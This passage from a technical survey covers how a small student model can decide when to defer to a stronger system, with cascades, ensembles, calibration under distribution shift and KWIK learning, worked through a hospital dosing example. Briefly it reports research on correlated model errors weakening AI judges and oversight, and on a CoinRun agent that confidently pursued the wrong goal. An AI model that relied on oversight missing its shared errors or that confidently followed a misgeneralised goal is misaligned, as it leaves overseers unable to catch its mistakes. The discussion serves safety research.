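Deferral can largely avoid these disputes because it doesn't need the two labels. A hospital can run the student and the stronger system on the same questions, check both sets of answers, and measure how much better the stronger system does. The stronger system can resolve the small student's errors if it doesn't share them. A pharmacist can resolve the missing weight by phoning the ward, but a model that sees only the nurse's message can't. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting from the practical task, such as abstaining,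 and defining the uncertainty to suit it.

Their evidence about measurement is harder to dismiss. They cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two kinds of doubt had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. When the correlation is that high, splitting the entropy gives a deferral rule little information beyond the student's total doubt.

The LLaMA probes suggest that a better signal is possible, because they distinguished between tokens on which the small model had about the same total doubt. But the probes predicted a larger model's confidence about single tokens, and Johnson's pairs measured how well a student knew its expert's answers. Neither team tested whether using its signal to decide when to defer makes the final answers more accurate. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a probe that way, but on only 26 arithmetic problems.

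## Disagreement among several students

Students that train on the same answers can still differ on a new question if those answers don't settle it. In the earlier kidney-score example, patients with scores of 30 and 50 left 20 possible cutoffs for halving the dose, from 31 to 50. If one student learns to halve below 35 and another below 45, they disagree about a score of 40, so the hospital should defer that question.

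El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy compares every rule that fits the data, whereas a hospital can compare only the few students it trains. If five students each learned one of the 20 possible rules at random, they would all agree about a score of 40 only about 6% of the time, but about a score of 48 they would all agree about 59% of the time, because only two of the 20 rules halve the dose there. Training also doesn't pick rules at random. If it tends to put the cutoff halfway between the two patients, every student learns a cutoff of 40 and the disagreement disappears, even though the data are no more informative.

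### Voting

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in 2017 as a simple way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. Several networks start from different random weights, train separately and then average their predictions. To use such a group for deferral, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Train $k$ students that differ in their starting weights, training answers or underlying model.
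2. Ask all of them the same question.
3. Find the most common answer and the share $v$ of students that gave it.
4. Give that answer if $v$ is above a cutoff, and otherwise defer.

The students must differ enough to disagree. Cui and Pei's language models were almost identical when they shared both starting weights and training answers. With only three students, $v$ can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the hospital can require either two or all three to agree. Averaging the probabilities the students give to the most common answer provides a finer scale.

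Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, built cascades this way from existing models, without training a deferral rule. In one test, three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered first. If they disagreed, the input went to three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and if those disagreed too, it went to a single model with 405 billion.

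Their guarantee starts from a cutoff at which the group keeps a question and gets it wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of all questions. Every other error of the cascade is one that the larger model also makes, so

$$P(\text{cascade wrong}) \le P(\text{larger model wrong}) + \epsilon.$$

As with the conformal cascade, $\epsilon$ is a share of all questions, so the error rate among kept answers can be higher than $\epsilon$. The guarantee also assumes that such a cutoff exists. Kolawole and colleagues estimate the cutoff from a small held-out dataset.

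Several students take more compute than one. If each of $k$ students uses a fraction $\gamma$ of the larger model's compute and they run one after another, the average compute per question is $k\gamma + d$ times the larger model's, where $d$ is the deferral rate. Three students that each use a fifth of the larger model's compute save compute overall only if they defer less than 40% of questions. If each uses a fiftieth, the saving holds at any deferral rate below 94%. In the hospital, five students take five seconds in total and the pharmacist takes twenty minutes, so the extra compute is mostly in training.

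Kolawole and colleagues report widely varying savings. Their cascade was 2 to 25 times cheaper than three existing language-model cascades under per-token pricing. Renting processors for it cost about a third as much as renting them for the best single model on image tasks, but only 10% to 30% less on language tasks. Its accuracy usually matched or slightly exceeded that of the best single model.

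They also suggest that agreement is likely to help in the three situations where Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence cutoffs fall short. That is doubtful for at least two of them. Agreement among small models doesn't directly measure where a specialist is strong, and on questions with noisy labels, the students may disagree even though the larger model can't do better. Pishehvar and colleagues add that, as far as they know, no earlier cascade study had checked its signal against the difficulty of the questions. An estimate of difficulty that takes little compute might therefore provide some of the benefit of agreement.

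### Agreement in meaning

Votes are easy to count when answers come from a fixed list. For free text, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, compared each model's answer with all the others. They gave it a score equal to its average similarity to them,

$$o_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \text{sim}(y_i, y_j).$$

If the highest score is above the cutoff, the cascade returns the answer with that score. Otherwise, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers. Soiffer and colleagues tried similarity measures that count shared words and others that compare meaning. Comparing meaning worked better on most tasks, though counting shared words was slightly better for short answers.

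They compared groups of three small models with cascades that used one small model's token probabilities. Each cascade below could spend 40% of the large model's compute:

| Task | Agreement | Token confidence | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French-to-English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
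| Trivia, with no passage | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The scores are accuracy for the two sets of questions, word overlap with a reference summary for the news, and a learned quality score for translation. Agreement matched or beat the large model on two of the four tasks. It also saved time. On questions about a passage, the cascade reached 98% of the large model's accuracy in 163 milliseconds per question, against the large model's 410, assuming the small models ran in parallel. But the advantages over token confidence are small, and Soiffer and colleagues chose the best cascade of each kind by its results on the same task. This probably favours agreement, because there were many possible groups of three to choose from.

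Trivia was the exception, which Soiffer and colleagues attribute to very short answers combined with weak small models. Only one of their small models was reasonably good at trivia. The others often disagreed with it because they lacked the relevant knowledge, so their disagreement was a poor indicator of whether it was right. Short answers alone can't be the cause, because answers to questions about a passage are also short. Disagreement among students may be similarly uninformative when a nurse asks about an obscure drug.

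On longer outputs, comparing a model's output with even a poor model's can help decide when to defer. For German-to-French translation, Soiffer and colleagues compared the outputs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one a third its size, and used the larger model's translation unless they deferred. Deferring based on this comparison gave an area under the curve of quality against deferral rate of 0.631. The best token-probability rule gave 0.626, and deferring at random gave 0.613.

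Similar outputs can also differ in an important way. Soiffer and colleagues expect this problem with code, where two programs can look alike even though only one works. Medication notes that differ only in the dose pose the same problem here as they do for semantic entropy.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied a theoretical imitator that learns from a mentor while it works. The imitator starts with a list of possible descriptions of how the mentor behaves, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the mentor acts. Before each action, it takes the set $\Pi^\alpha$ of descriptions that are still plausible. A description belongs if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The imitator then takes action $a$ with the lowest probability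 that any plausible description gives it,

$$p(a) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi(a), \qquad P(\text{ask}) = 1 - \sum_a p(a),$$

and uses the leftover probability to ask the mentor.

Suppose three plausible descriptions of the pharmacist give "halve the dose" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and give "full dose" the remaining probability. The lowest values for the two actions are 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, so the imitator asks the other 60% of the time. If every description instead gives two equally good antibiotics a probability of 0.5 each, the lowest values add up to 1 and the imitator never asks. The method therefore distinguishes uncertainty about the mentor from variation in the mentor's own choices.

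Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the learner could restart after a disaster, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. They do assume that a correct description of the mentor is on the list. If its prior weight is $w$ and $\alpha$ is smaller than $w$, it stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. When it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the mentor's, and events that would be extremely unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator. The imitator also asks less and less often. With $|A|$ possible actions and $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$,

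$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Big).$$

In one illustration, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million descriptions of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it queried the agent about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

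The proven limits are far weaker than that result. With two possible actions, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the correct description stays in the set with 99% probability, and the bound on requests for help is about $4.8 \times 10^{19}$. A hospital with 1,000 questions a week could ask for help with every one for 900 trillion years without exceeding it. The bound on harmful events is just as loose, since over 1,000 questions it constrains only events that the pharmacist would cause with a probability below roughly $10^{-158{,}000{,}000}$.

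Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on $\alpha$ and $w$ is a weakness, and suggest that an initial period of watching the mentor would usually raise $w$. But even with $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the bound is almost a billion. The method must also keep track of every description on the list, which is impractical for anything as complex as a language model. They also concede that it is often unrealistic to assume the list contains a correct description. This is especially unrealistic for a distilled student, which is too small to reproduce the amplified system. A handful of trained students can imitate the rule of asking when plausible models disagree, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

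### Mistakes that students share

Voting helps most when students make different mistakes. If two students are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer on at most 1% of questions. If one student instead repeats 60% of the other's mistakes, that rises to 6%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models and another 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

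The 60% figure is not the chance that one model repeats another's mistake, because it leaves out questions that only one of them got wrong. Among four-option questions that at least one model got wrong, a typical pair gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time. If two models each have error rate $e$ and are both wrong on a share $b$ of questions, then

$$0.60\,b = 0.24\,(2e - b),$$

which gives $b = 0.57e$. They give the same wrong answer on $0.60 \times 0.57e = 0.34e$, so each repeats about a third of the other's mistakes.

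Here is what this means for two students that are each wrong 10% of the time, if the hospital keeps only the answers they agree on:

| Mistakes that the other student repeats | Same wrong answer | Deferral rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent, yes-or-no questions) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 34% (typical pair in Kim's data) | 3.4% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 6% | 8% | 6.5% |

Shared mistakes raise selective risk and lower the deferral rate, so a hospital that tracked only the deferral rate might think its students had improved.

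Some pairs of models give the same wrong answer far more often than is typical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 had no publicly stated connection, yet both were wrong on about 22% of the four-option questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 74% agreement when both are wrong, up from 60%. The questions may explain part of this, because an accurate model's remaining errors are probably on questions with one especially tempting wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error.

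Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that also uses the models' probabilities. They calculate how often two models would agree if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$. Their score is

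$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones. On four-option questions, the typical pair in the table above would agree 89% of the time and score about 0.42, while independent students would agree 81% of the time. Goel and colleagues report that scores rise as models become more capable. If that continues, better students will make fewer mistakes, but voting will catch a smaller share of them.

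Using another language model to check the students' answers has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging answers overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A hospital should therefore set its voting cutoff using answers that people have checked.

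### What a common teacher adds

Students of one amplified system have more in common than most pairs of the 349 models that Kim and colleagues studied. The closest evidence comes from those models, where sharing an architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points and sharing a company raised it by about 7. Learning from the same teacher's answers could well have a larger effect.

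Cui and Pei's analysis of linear regression shows why. If the teacher's coefficients are $\theta_T$ and the true ones are $\theta^*$, a student's expected squared error on $n$ test questions $X$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert X(\theta_T - \theta^*)\rVert^2 + V + \sigma^2,$$

where $V$ is the variance between students and $\sigma^2$ is noise in the outcomes themselves. Comparing students can reveal $V$, but the teacher's own error, the first term, is the same for all of them. If the amplified system misses an interaction between two drugs, a hundred students can miss it unanimously.

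When students copy an error from the amplified system, they agree on it, so their disagreement can't flag it. Sending those questions back wouldn't help, because the amplified system can't correct its own errors. But these errors do limit how far the hospital can trust a unanimous vote. If the amplified system is wrong on 2% of questions and every student copies those answers, the students will agree on a wrong answer at least 2% of the time, however many of them vote.

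The more serious errors are those that all the students make and the teacher doesn't. Students of the same size may all be too small to answer the same rare questions. They may also all lack the kidney results that the amplified system looked up, and so all give the dose that suits most patients. In the photograph test described earlier, disagreement did not reveal the networks' extra errors on the harder images.

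A hospital can reduce these shared errors by building its students on different models. It could also have a different pharmacist teach each student, which would expose some of the pharmacists' individual mistakes. But three pharmacists would have to answer three times as many training questions between them, or each student would learn from a third as many. To see whether either change worked, the hospital can test all its students on the same checked questions and count how many of one student's errors the others repeat.

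### Keeping the disagreement in one student

Running several students may take too long when each question needs thousands of calls, as it might inside an amplified system. Distilling them into one student that matches their average prediction would lose the disagreement. In the earlier example, both models gave a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, but one gave 0.99 and the other 0.01 on the question about an obscure drug, so the average is 0.5 for both questions.

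Malinin and others proposed ensemble distribution distillation in 2020 to compress a group of models while keeping this difference. Instead of one set of probabilities, the new student predicts how the group's probabilities are spread out. For a yes-or-no question, it can do this with two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, that define a beta distribution over the probability of "yes". Training raises the likelihood of the predictions $p_m$ that the $M$ original models made:

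$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \text{Beta}\big(p_m \mid a(x), b(x)\big).$$

The average prediction is $a/(a+b)$, and the variance around it shrinks as $a+b$ grows. For the coin, the student should learn large, equal values, such as $a = b = 500$, which put almost all of the distribution close to 0.5. For the drug, the best fit is about $a = b = 0.24$, which puts most of the distribution near 0 and 1. Questions with more than two answers need one such number per answer, which gives a Dirichlet distribution. The hospital can use these numbers to calculate both the average prediction and the mutual information in a single run.

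The original students tend to agree on the questions they trained on, so the new student needs other questions to learn where they disagree. The original students can supply the targets for these without the pharmacist's help. But the new student can only learn the disagreement they had, so if the original students all confidently make the same mistake, it learns both the mistake and their agreement on it.

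## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence cutoffs work best if the student's confidence falls as questions become less like its training questions. It often does fall, but not enough, and on some inputs it rises. One cause is that a network's arithmetic can push its scores for different answers further apart on extreme inputs. Another is that the student may rely on a shortcut that always worked in training but doesn't apply to the new question.

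### Far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common kind of classifier, the ReLU network, assigns one answer a probability close to 1 on inputs far enough from its training data. ReLU units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. If the network's input is a single number, the graph of each answer's score is a line with a finite number of bends. Beyond the last bend, every score follows a straight line, and the gap between lines with different slopes keeps growing. The softmax formula turns that gap into a probability close to 1.

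Suppose a student chooses between a low and a high dose from the patient's weight $w$, and it trained on patients between 40 and 120 kilograms. Beyond the last bend, the high dose's score exceeds the low dose's by $0.05(w - 80)$, so the student's confidence in the high dose is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.05(w-80)}}.$$

The student's confidence in the high dose is 0.88 at 120 kilograms and 0.998 at 200. If a nurse enters a newborn's weight in grams, as 3,200, that confidence differs from 1 by about $10^{-68}$, even though a newborn is the patient least able to tolerate the high dose.

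The proof for many inputs uses the same idea. The network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are linear. For any input $x$, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region as the multiplier $\alpha$ grows. The answer whose score grows fastest then receives nearly all the probability. This requires the answers' slopes to differ, which Hein and colleagues expect of almost any trained network.

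Adjusting the temperature doesn't prevent this, because it only divides the gap between scores by a constant. With a temperature of 10, the confidence for the newborn would still be 0.9999998. Some other designs avoid the problem. For example, a radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples, so it gives every answer about the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

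Real inputs often can't move arbitrarily far from the training data, because values such as pixel brightness have a fixed range. To account for this, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these meaningless images.

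The theorem doesn't directly apply to language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and their layers usually rescale their activations. Shortcuts are probably the greater danger for the hospital's student model.

### Shortcuts that stop working

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retell a parable about an army network that learned to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to measure brightness. They report a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because each type of slide had been made on a different day.

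An American tank in bright sunshine is close to the training data, since the tank and the sunshine are both familiar and only the combination is new. The brightness cue is as strong as it was in training, so the network can confidently classify the tank as Soviet.

The same could happen to the hospital's student. Suppose every training question about a certain antibiotic came from the kidney ward, where halving the dose was right. The student can learn to link the antibiotic's name with "halve it" and ignore the kidney results. If the maternity ward later asks about the antibiotic, the student may recommend half the dose with a confidence of 0.97. Asking again won't expose the error if the student consistently repeats its wrong answers, as Gemma3-1B did. Other students trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut.

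*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, describes an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies, and never looked hesitant. Its training was equally consistent with two goals, collecting the coin and reaching the wall. Plaut argues that better generalisation cannot settle this kind of ambiguity, because the training data lacks the information needed to do so, and that the agent should ask for help instead.

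### A cutoff chosen on familiar questions

These errors damage deferral in two ways. The hospital chooses its confidence cutoff using familiar questions, on which the same confidence corresponds to a different error rate. The student also answers the questions it is confidently wrong about instead of deferring them to the stronger system.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured the first effect. They trained BERT, an early language model, to find answers in Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They then tested it on a mixture that was half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other sources, such as news articles and trivia. The model's probabilities were lower on average for the unfamiliar questions, but they still overstated its accuracy. Among answers with a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD questions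 and 45% on unfamiliar ones.

In their results, the model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly without abstaining. A designer who wanted 80% accuracy and checked only those questions would therefore let it answer everything. Its accuracy on the five other sources ranged from 18% to 48% and averaged 39%, so accuracy on the mixture would be about 60%, and no question would reach a stronger system.

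Choosing the cutoff on the mixture brings overall accuracy back to the target, but accuracy still differs widely between familiar and unfamiliar questions. At about 80% overall accuracy, the model was right on 92% of the familiar questions it answered and only 58% of the unfamiliar ones. Some of those errors came from strict grading. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of the most confident errors on trivia questions and found that 62 were acceptable answers or slightly different selections of text.

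The second effect makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose a new children's ward sends 100 questions a week, and the student keeps 85 of them and gets 25 of those wrong. The pharmacist answers the other 15 and has no reason to suspect that the cutoff has failed. The deferral rate hardly changes. Even checking ten of the nearly 1,000 kept answers at random each week would find one of these errors only about once a month.

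### How calibration changes under shift

Correcting confidence on familiar data does not protect it elsewhere. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on image classifiers by blurring, darkening and otherwise distorting the test images in 80 ways. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for the median distortion and for the one at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded:

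| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature adjusted on clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Adjusting the temperature helped, but much less as the distortions grew stronger. On online advertisements, where the researchers replaced some of the input data with random values, the adjustment made calibration slightly worse than no correction. Averaging several networks did best on the images, and five networks provided most of the benefit.

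Averaging was not enough on a harder problem, in which classifiers trained on DNA from ten kinds of bacteria also received sequences from 60 other kinds. The classifiers could name only the original ten, so every answer about the other 60 was wrong. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, and a system that deferred only below 0.9 would have kept all of these answers, including the wrong ones.

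The newer language models described earlier, from Damani and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, were also worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that distribution shift can make a cascade's confidence cutoff unreliable even when the second model is an expert.

### Detectors, calibrators and distances

A hospital could train a separate detector to recognise unfamiliar questions and defer all of them. Kamath and colleagues compared this with a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the main model's answer is right. Their calibrator used the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. It trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one other source, and they tested it on SQuAD mixed with a third source that it had never seen. The table shows the share of questions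 each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over 20 pairs of sources:

| Signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

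The detector did worse than the model's own probability because the model gets some unfamiliar questions right. The detector also can't identify errors on familiar questions.

The calibrator did little to reduce errors on unfamiliar questions. According to the breakdown by source, it kept about 36% of them at the 80% target, with 60% accuracy, while the model's own probability kept about 37%, with 58% accuracy. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from keeping more familiar questions, which the calibrator could do because it separated familiar from unfamiliar questions better. A hospital that used it would save the pharmacist's time, but the student would still wrongly answer about two in five of the unfamiliar questions it kept, by the same strict grading.

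The calibrator's performance also depends on which unfamiliar data it was trained on. Training on trivia questions helped with another quiz dataset that used similar web passages, but no source helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A calibrator trained on questions from a children's ward might therefore help with a newborn unit but not with drug trials. Averaging 30 runs of the model, with random parts switched off in each, did slightly better than the calibrator at the 80% target and needed no extra data, but it took 30 times as much computation to run.

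A third approach measures how far a question lies from the training questions inside the student. The simplest version records the activations $\mathbf{h}$ for every training question, calculates their mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and gives a new question the distance

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{h}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mathbf{h}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu})}.$$

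The hospital would defer questions beyond some distance. This takes little computation and could catch the question about the newborn whose weight is in grams. But it can fail when the student relies on shortcuts, because activations reflect the features the student has learned to use. If the student doesn't use the ward a question comes from, a maternity ward question about the antibiotic may have almost the same activations as one from the kidney ward.

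Results from CoinRun partly support this. In a 2026 study that Plaut describes, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Methods that drew a boundary around the training data, in the images or in the agent's activations, did no better than asking for help at random, and neither did measuring disagreement among several agents. Plaut suggests that moving one small object is a subtler change than these methods usually face. Using the agent's own action probabilities worked better, as did a rule that asked with a fixed probability at every step and so was more likely to ask on long levels. That rule worked because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm, whereas a student giving wrong doses would do harm before the rule made it ask for help.

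Designers can also train the main model to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images, altered each one slightly to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on its own task. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects, its average confidence stayed at 0.76. Training on noise taught the network to doubt images that don't look like photographs, but most of the unfamiliar questions a hospital receives will look like ordinary ones.

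### A student that knows what it knows

A guarantee for unfamiliar questions must rest on an assumption other than their resemblance to the checked ones, usually one about the rule that produces the right answers.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines such a guarantee, called KWIK learning. An adversary picks the true rule from a known set $H$, then picks the questions one at a time. The student must either answer each question or say "I don't know", in which case it is told the answer. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every answer it gives must be within $\epsilon$ of the truth. The number of times it says "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed limit, whatever the adversary chooses.

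If $H$ is finite and the answers contain no noise, the student can use El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy, answering only when all the remaining rules agree. Each deferral eliminates at least one rule, so the student defers at most $|H| - 1$ times.

One of the paper's examples involves a bar where one customer starts fights and another prevents them. In a hospital version, one of three drugs, A, B and C, causes a rash, and one of the other two prevents it. There are $3 \times 2 = 6$ possible rules, so the limit is five deferrals. Suppose that B causes the rash and A prevents it, which the student doesn't know:

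| The patient takes | Remaining rules that predict a rash | Student | Truth | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 of 6 | Answers "no rash" | No rash | 6 |
| A | 2 of 6 | Defers | No rash | 4 |
| A and B | 1 of 4 | Defers | No rash | 3 |
| B | 1 of 3 | Defers | Rash | 1 |
| B and C | 1 of 1 | Answers "rash" | Rash | 1 |

The student defers three times and makes no errors. It can answer the first question without having seen any patients, because the preventing drug is present under every rule. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged that question. On the third question, three of the four remaining rules predict no rash, so a student that gave them equal weight would be 75% confident, but a KWIK student still has to ask.

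The number of deferrals can become impractical. Suppose a drug is safe only if a certain unknown subset of 40 conditions all hold. A student that guesses "unsafe" whenever it doesn't know makes at most 41 mistakes before it learns the rule. A student that may never make a mistake could need on the order of $2^{20}$ deferrals, or about a million. Noise also adds to the cost. To learn a single probability to within 0.05, with 95% certainty, the student may need

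$$\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.05^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05} \approx 738$$

deferrals. And, as with the zero-error strategy, the guarantee of accuracy disappears if the true rule is not in $H$.

### Noticing that the training data are ambiguous

Taylor and colleagues propose a related goal for richer systems, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. The tank classifier should detect that its photographs include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask what the user meant. The researchers want guarantees as strong as no significant mistakes after some initial period, and cite KWIK learning as a precedent. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from MIRI, the nonprofit institute where they worked, also treats KWIK learning as part of this problem.

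No existing method guarantees this, and Taylor and colleagues explain why. A Bayesian classifier, which assigns probabilities to many possible rules, would be uncertain about a cloudy Soviet tank only if one of its variables represented whether brightness matters. Active learning keeps several plausible rules and selects inputs whose labels would distinguish between them, such as an American tank in sunshine. But its guarantees hold only if the rules are very simple or the test inputs resemble the training inputs. Conformal prediction relies on nearly the same assumption of similarity, and being right 95% of the time is not enough when one error could be disastrous.

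The LessWrong page *inductive ambiguity* adds that this problem may differ from the usual one of learning a boundary from as few labels as possible. A person shown the tank photographs might ask in words whether the user wanted to distinguish tanks or weather. In the hospital, a student that could do this might ask the pharmacist once whether the antibiotic's dose depends on the patient's kidneys or only on the drug, and the answer would settle every later question of that kind.

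### Arbitrary questions, seen in advance

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for arbitrary new questions, even ones an adversary chooses after studying the student. The guarantee requires the student to see a batch of the new questions, without their answers, before it decides which to answer itself.

Suppose a drug is dangerous in one unknown range of ages, and the student has records of 1,000 adults who took it safely. The dangerous range must lie between two neighboring recorded ages, below the youngest, or above the oldest. Next week's batch includes 40 questions about infants, and no gap between recorded adult ages contains more than two questions. The student defers the infants and answers "safe" for everyone else. If the dangerous range is in one of the adult gaps, the student makes at most two errors. Without access to the batch, it couldn't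 count the questions in each gap, so it would have to defer every age that doesn't exactly match a record.

The general method first trains a student in the ordinary way. It then searches for a rival rule that agrees with the student on the training questions but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It defers the questions where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rivals. With high probability, given enough examples, the result satisfies

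$$P_{\text{old}}(\text{defer}) + P_{\text{new}}(\text{keep, wrong}) \le \epsilon,$$

where "old" refers to questions like those in training and "new" to the ones the student now faces.

The student may defer a large share of the new questions. Its deferral rate on them is at most its rate on the old questions plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a tenth of next week's questions come from a ward unlike any in training and the rest are as before, the distance is 0.1, so the student defers at most about ten percentage points more than usual. If the hospital moves the student to a children's clinic where every question is new, the student may defer all of them.

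Examining questions as a batch also exposes repeated errors. An adversary who finds one question the student gets wrong can send it a hundred times, and no rule that judges each question separately will detect the repetition. Errors can also repeat without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which might miss COVID in each scan but could flag a sudden cluster of similar ones. Nurses can't wait for a week's questions to accumulate, but the hospital could run the method every night and recheck the answers it flags.

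The guarantee also requires more data than ordinary learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sample large enough for a 1% error rate on familiar questions gives only about 10% under this guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this gap. The main result assumes that some rule available to the student is always right. If the best available rule is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of both old and new questions, no method can guarantee that errors and deferrals together stay below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. That limit is around 10% for a distilled student whose best possible version errs on 1% of questions.

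Goldwasser and colleagues ran a small test in which they trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A simple version of their method was highly accurate on the letters it kept, and most of those it rejected were capitals. They warn against relying on rejection when the unfamiliar inputs come mainly from one group of people. For example, if the hospital's student had trained almost entirely on adults, it would defer most questions about children, and children would wait twenty minutes for answers that adults get in a second. The researchers recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases, even if it costs more.

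## High-stakes inputs on which the student is confident

A well-calibrated student that is 99.9% sure of its answers gets about one in a thousand wrong. That is good enough for a question about when to take a vitamin tablet. But an overdose of injected potassium chloride can stop the heart, so the hospital may want the pharmacist to answer questions about it even when the student is this confident. Chow's rule and the two-model rule, as given so far, don't account for this difference because they treat all wrong answers as equally bad.

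### Weighing the harm of an error

Let $h(x)$ be the harm that a wrong answer to question $x$ would do, in the same units as the cost of deferral $c$. Deferring lowers the expected harm by $h(x)$ times the reduction in the probability of error, so the student should defer when

$$h(x)\,\big(p_A(x) - p_S(x)\big) > c.$$

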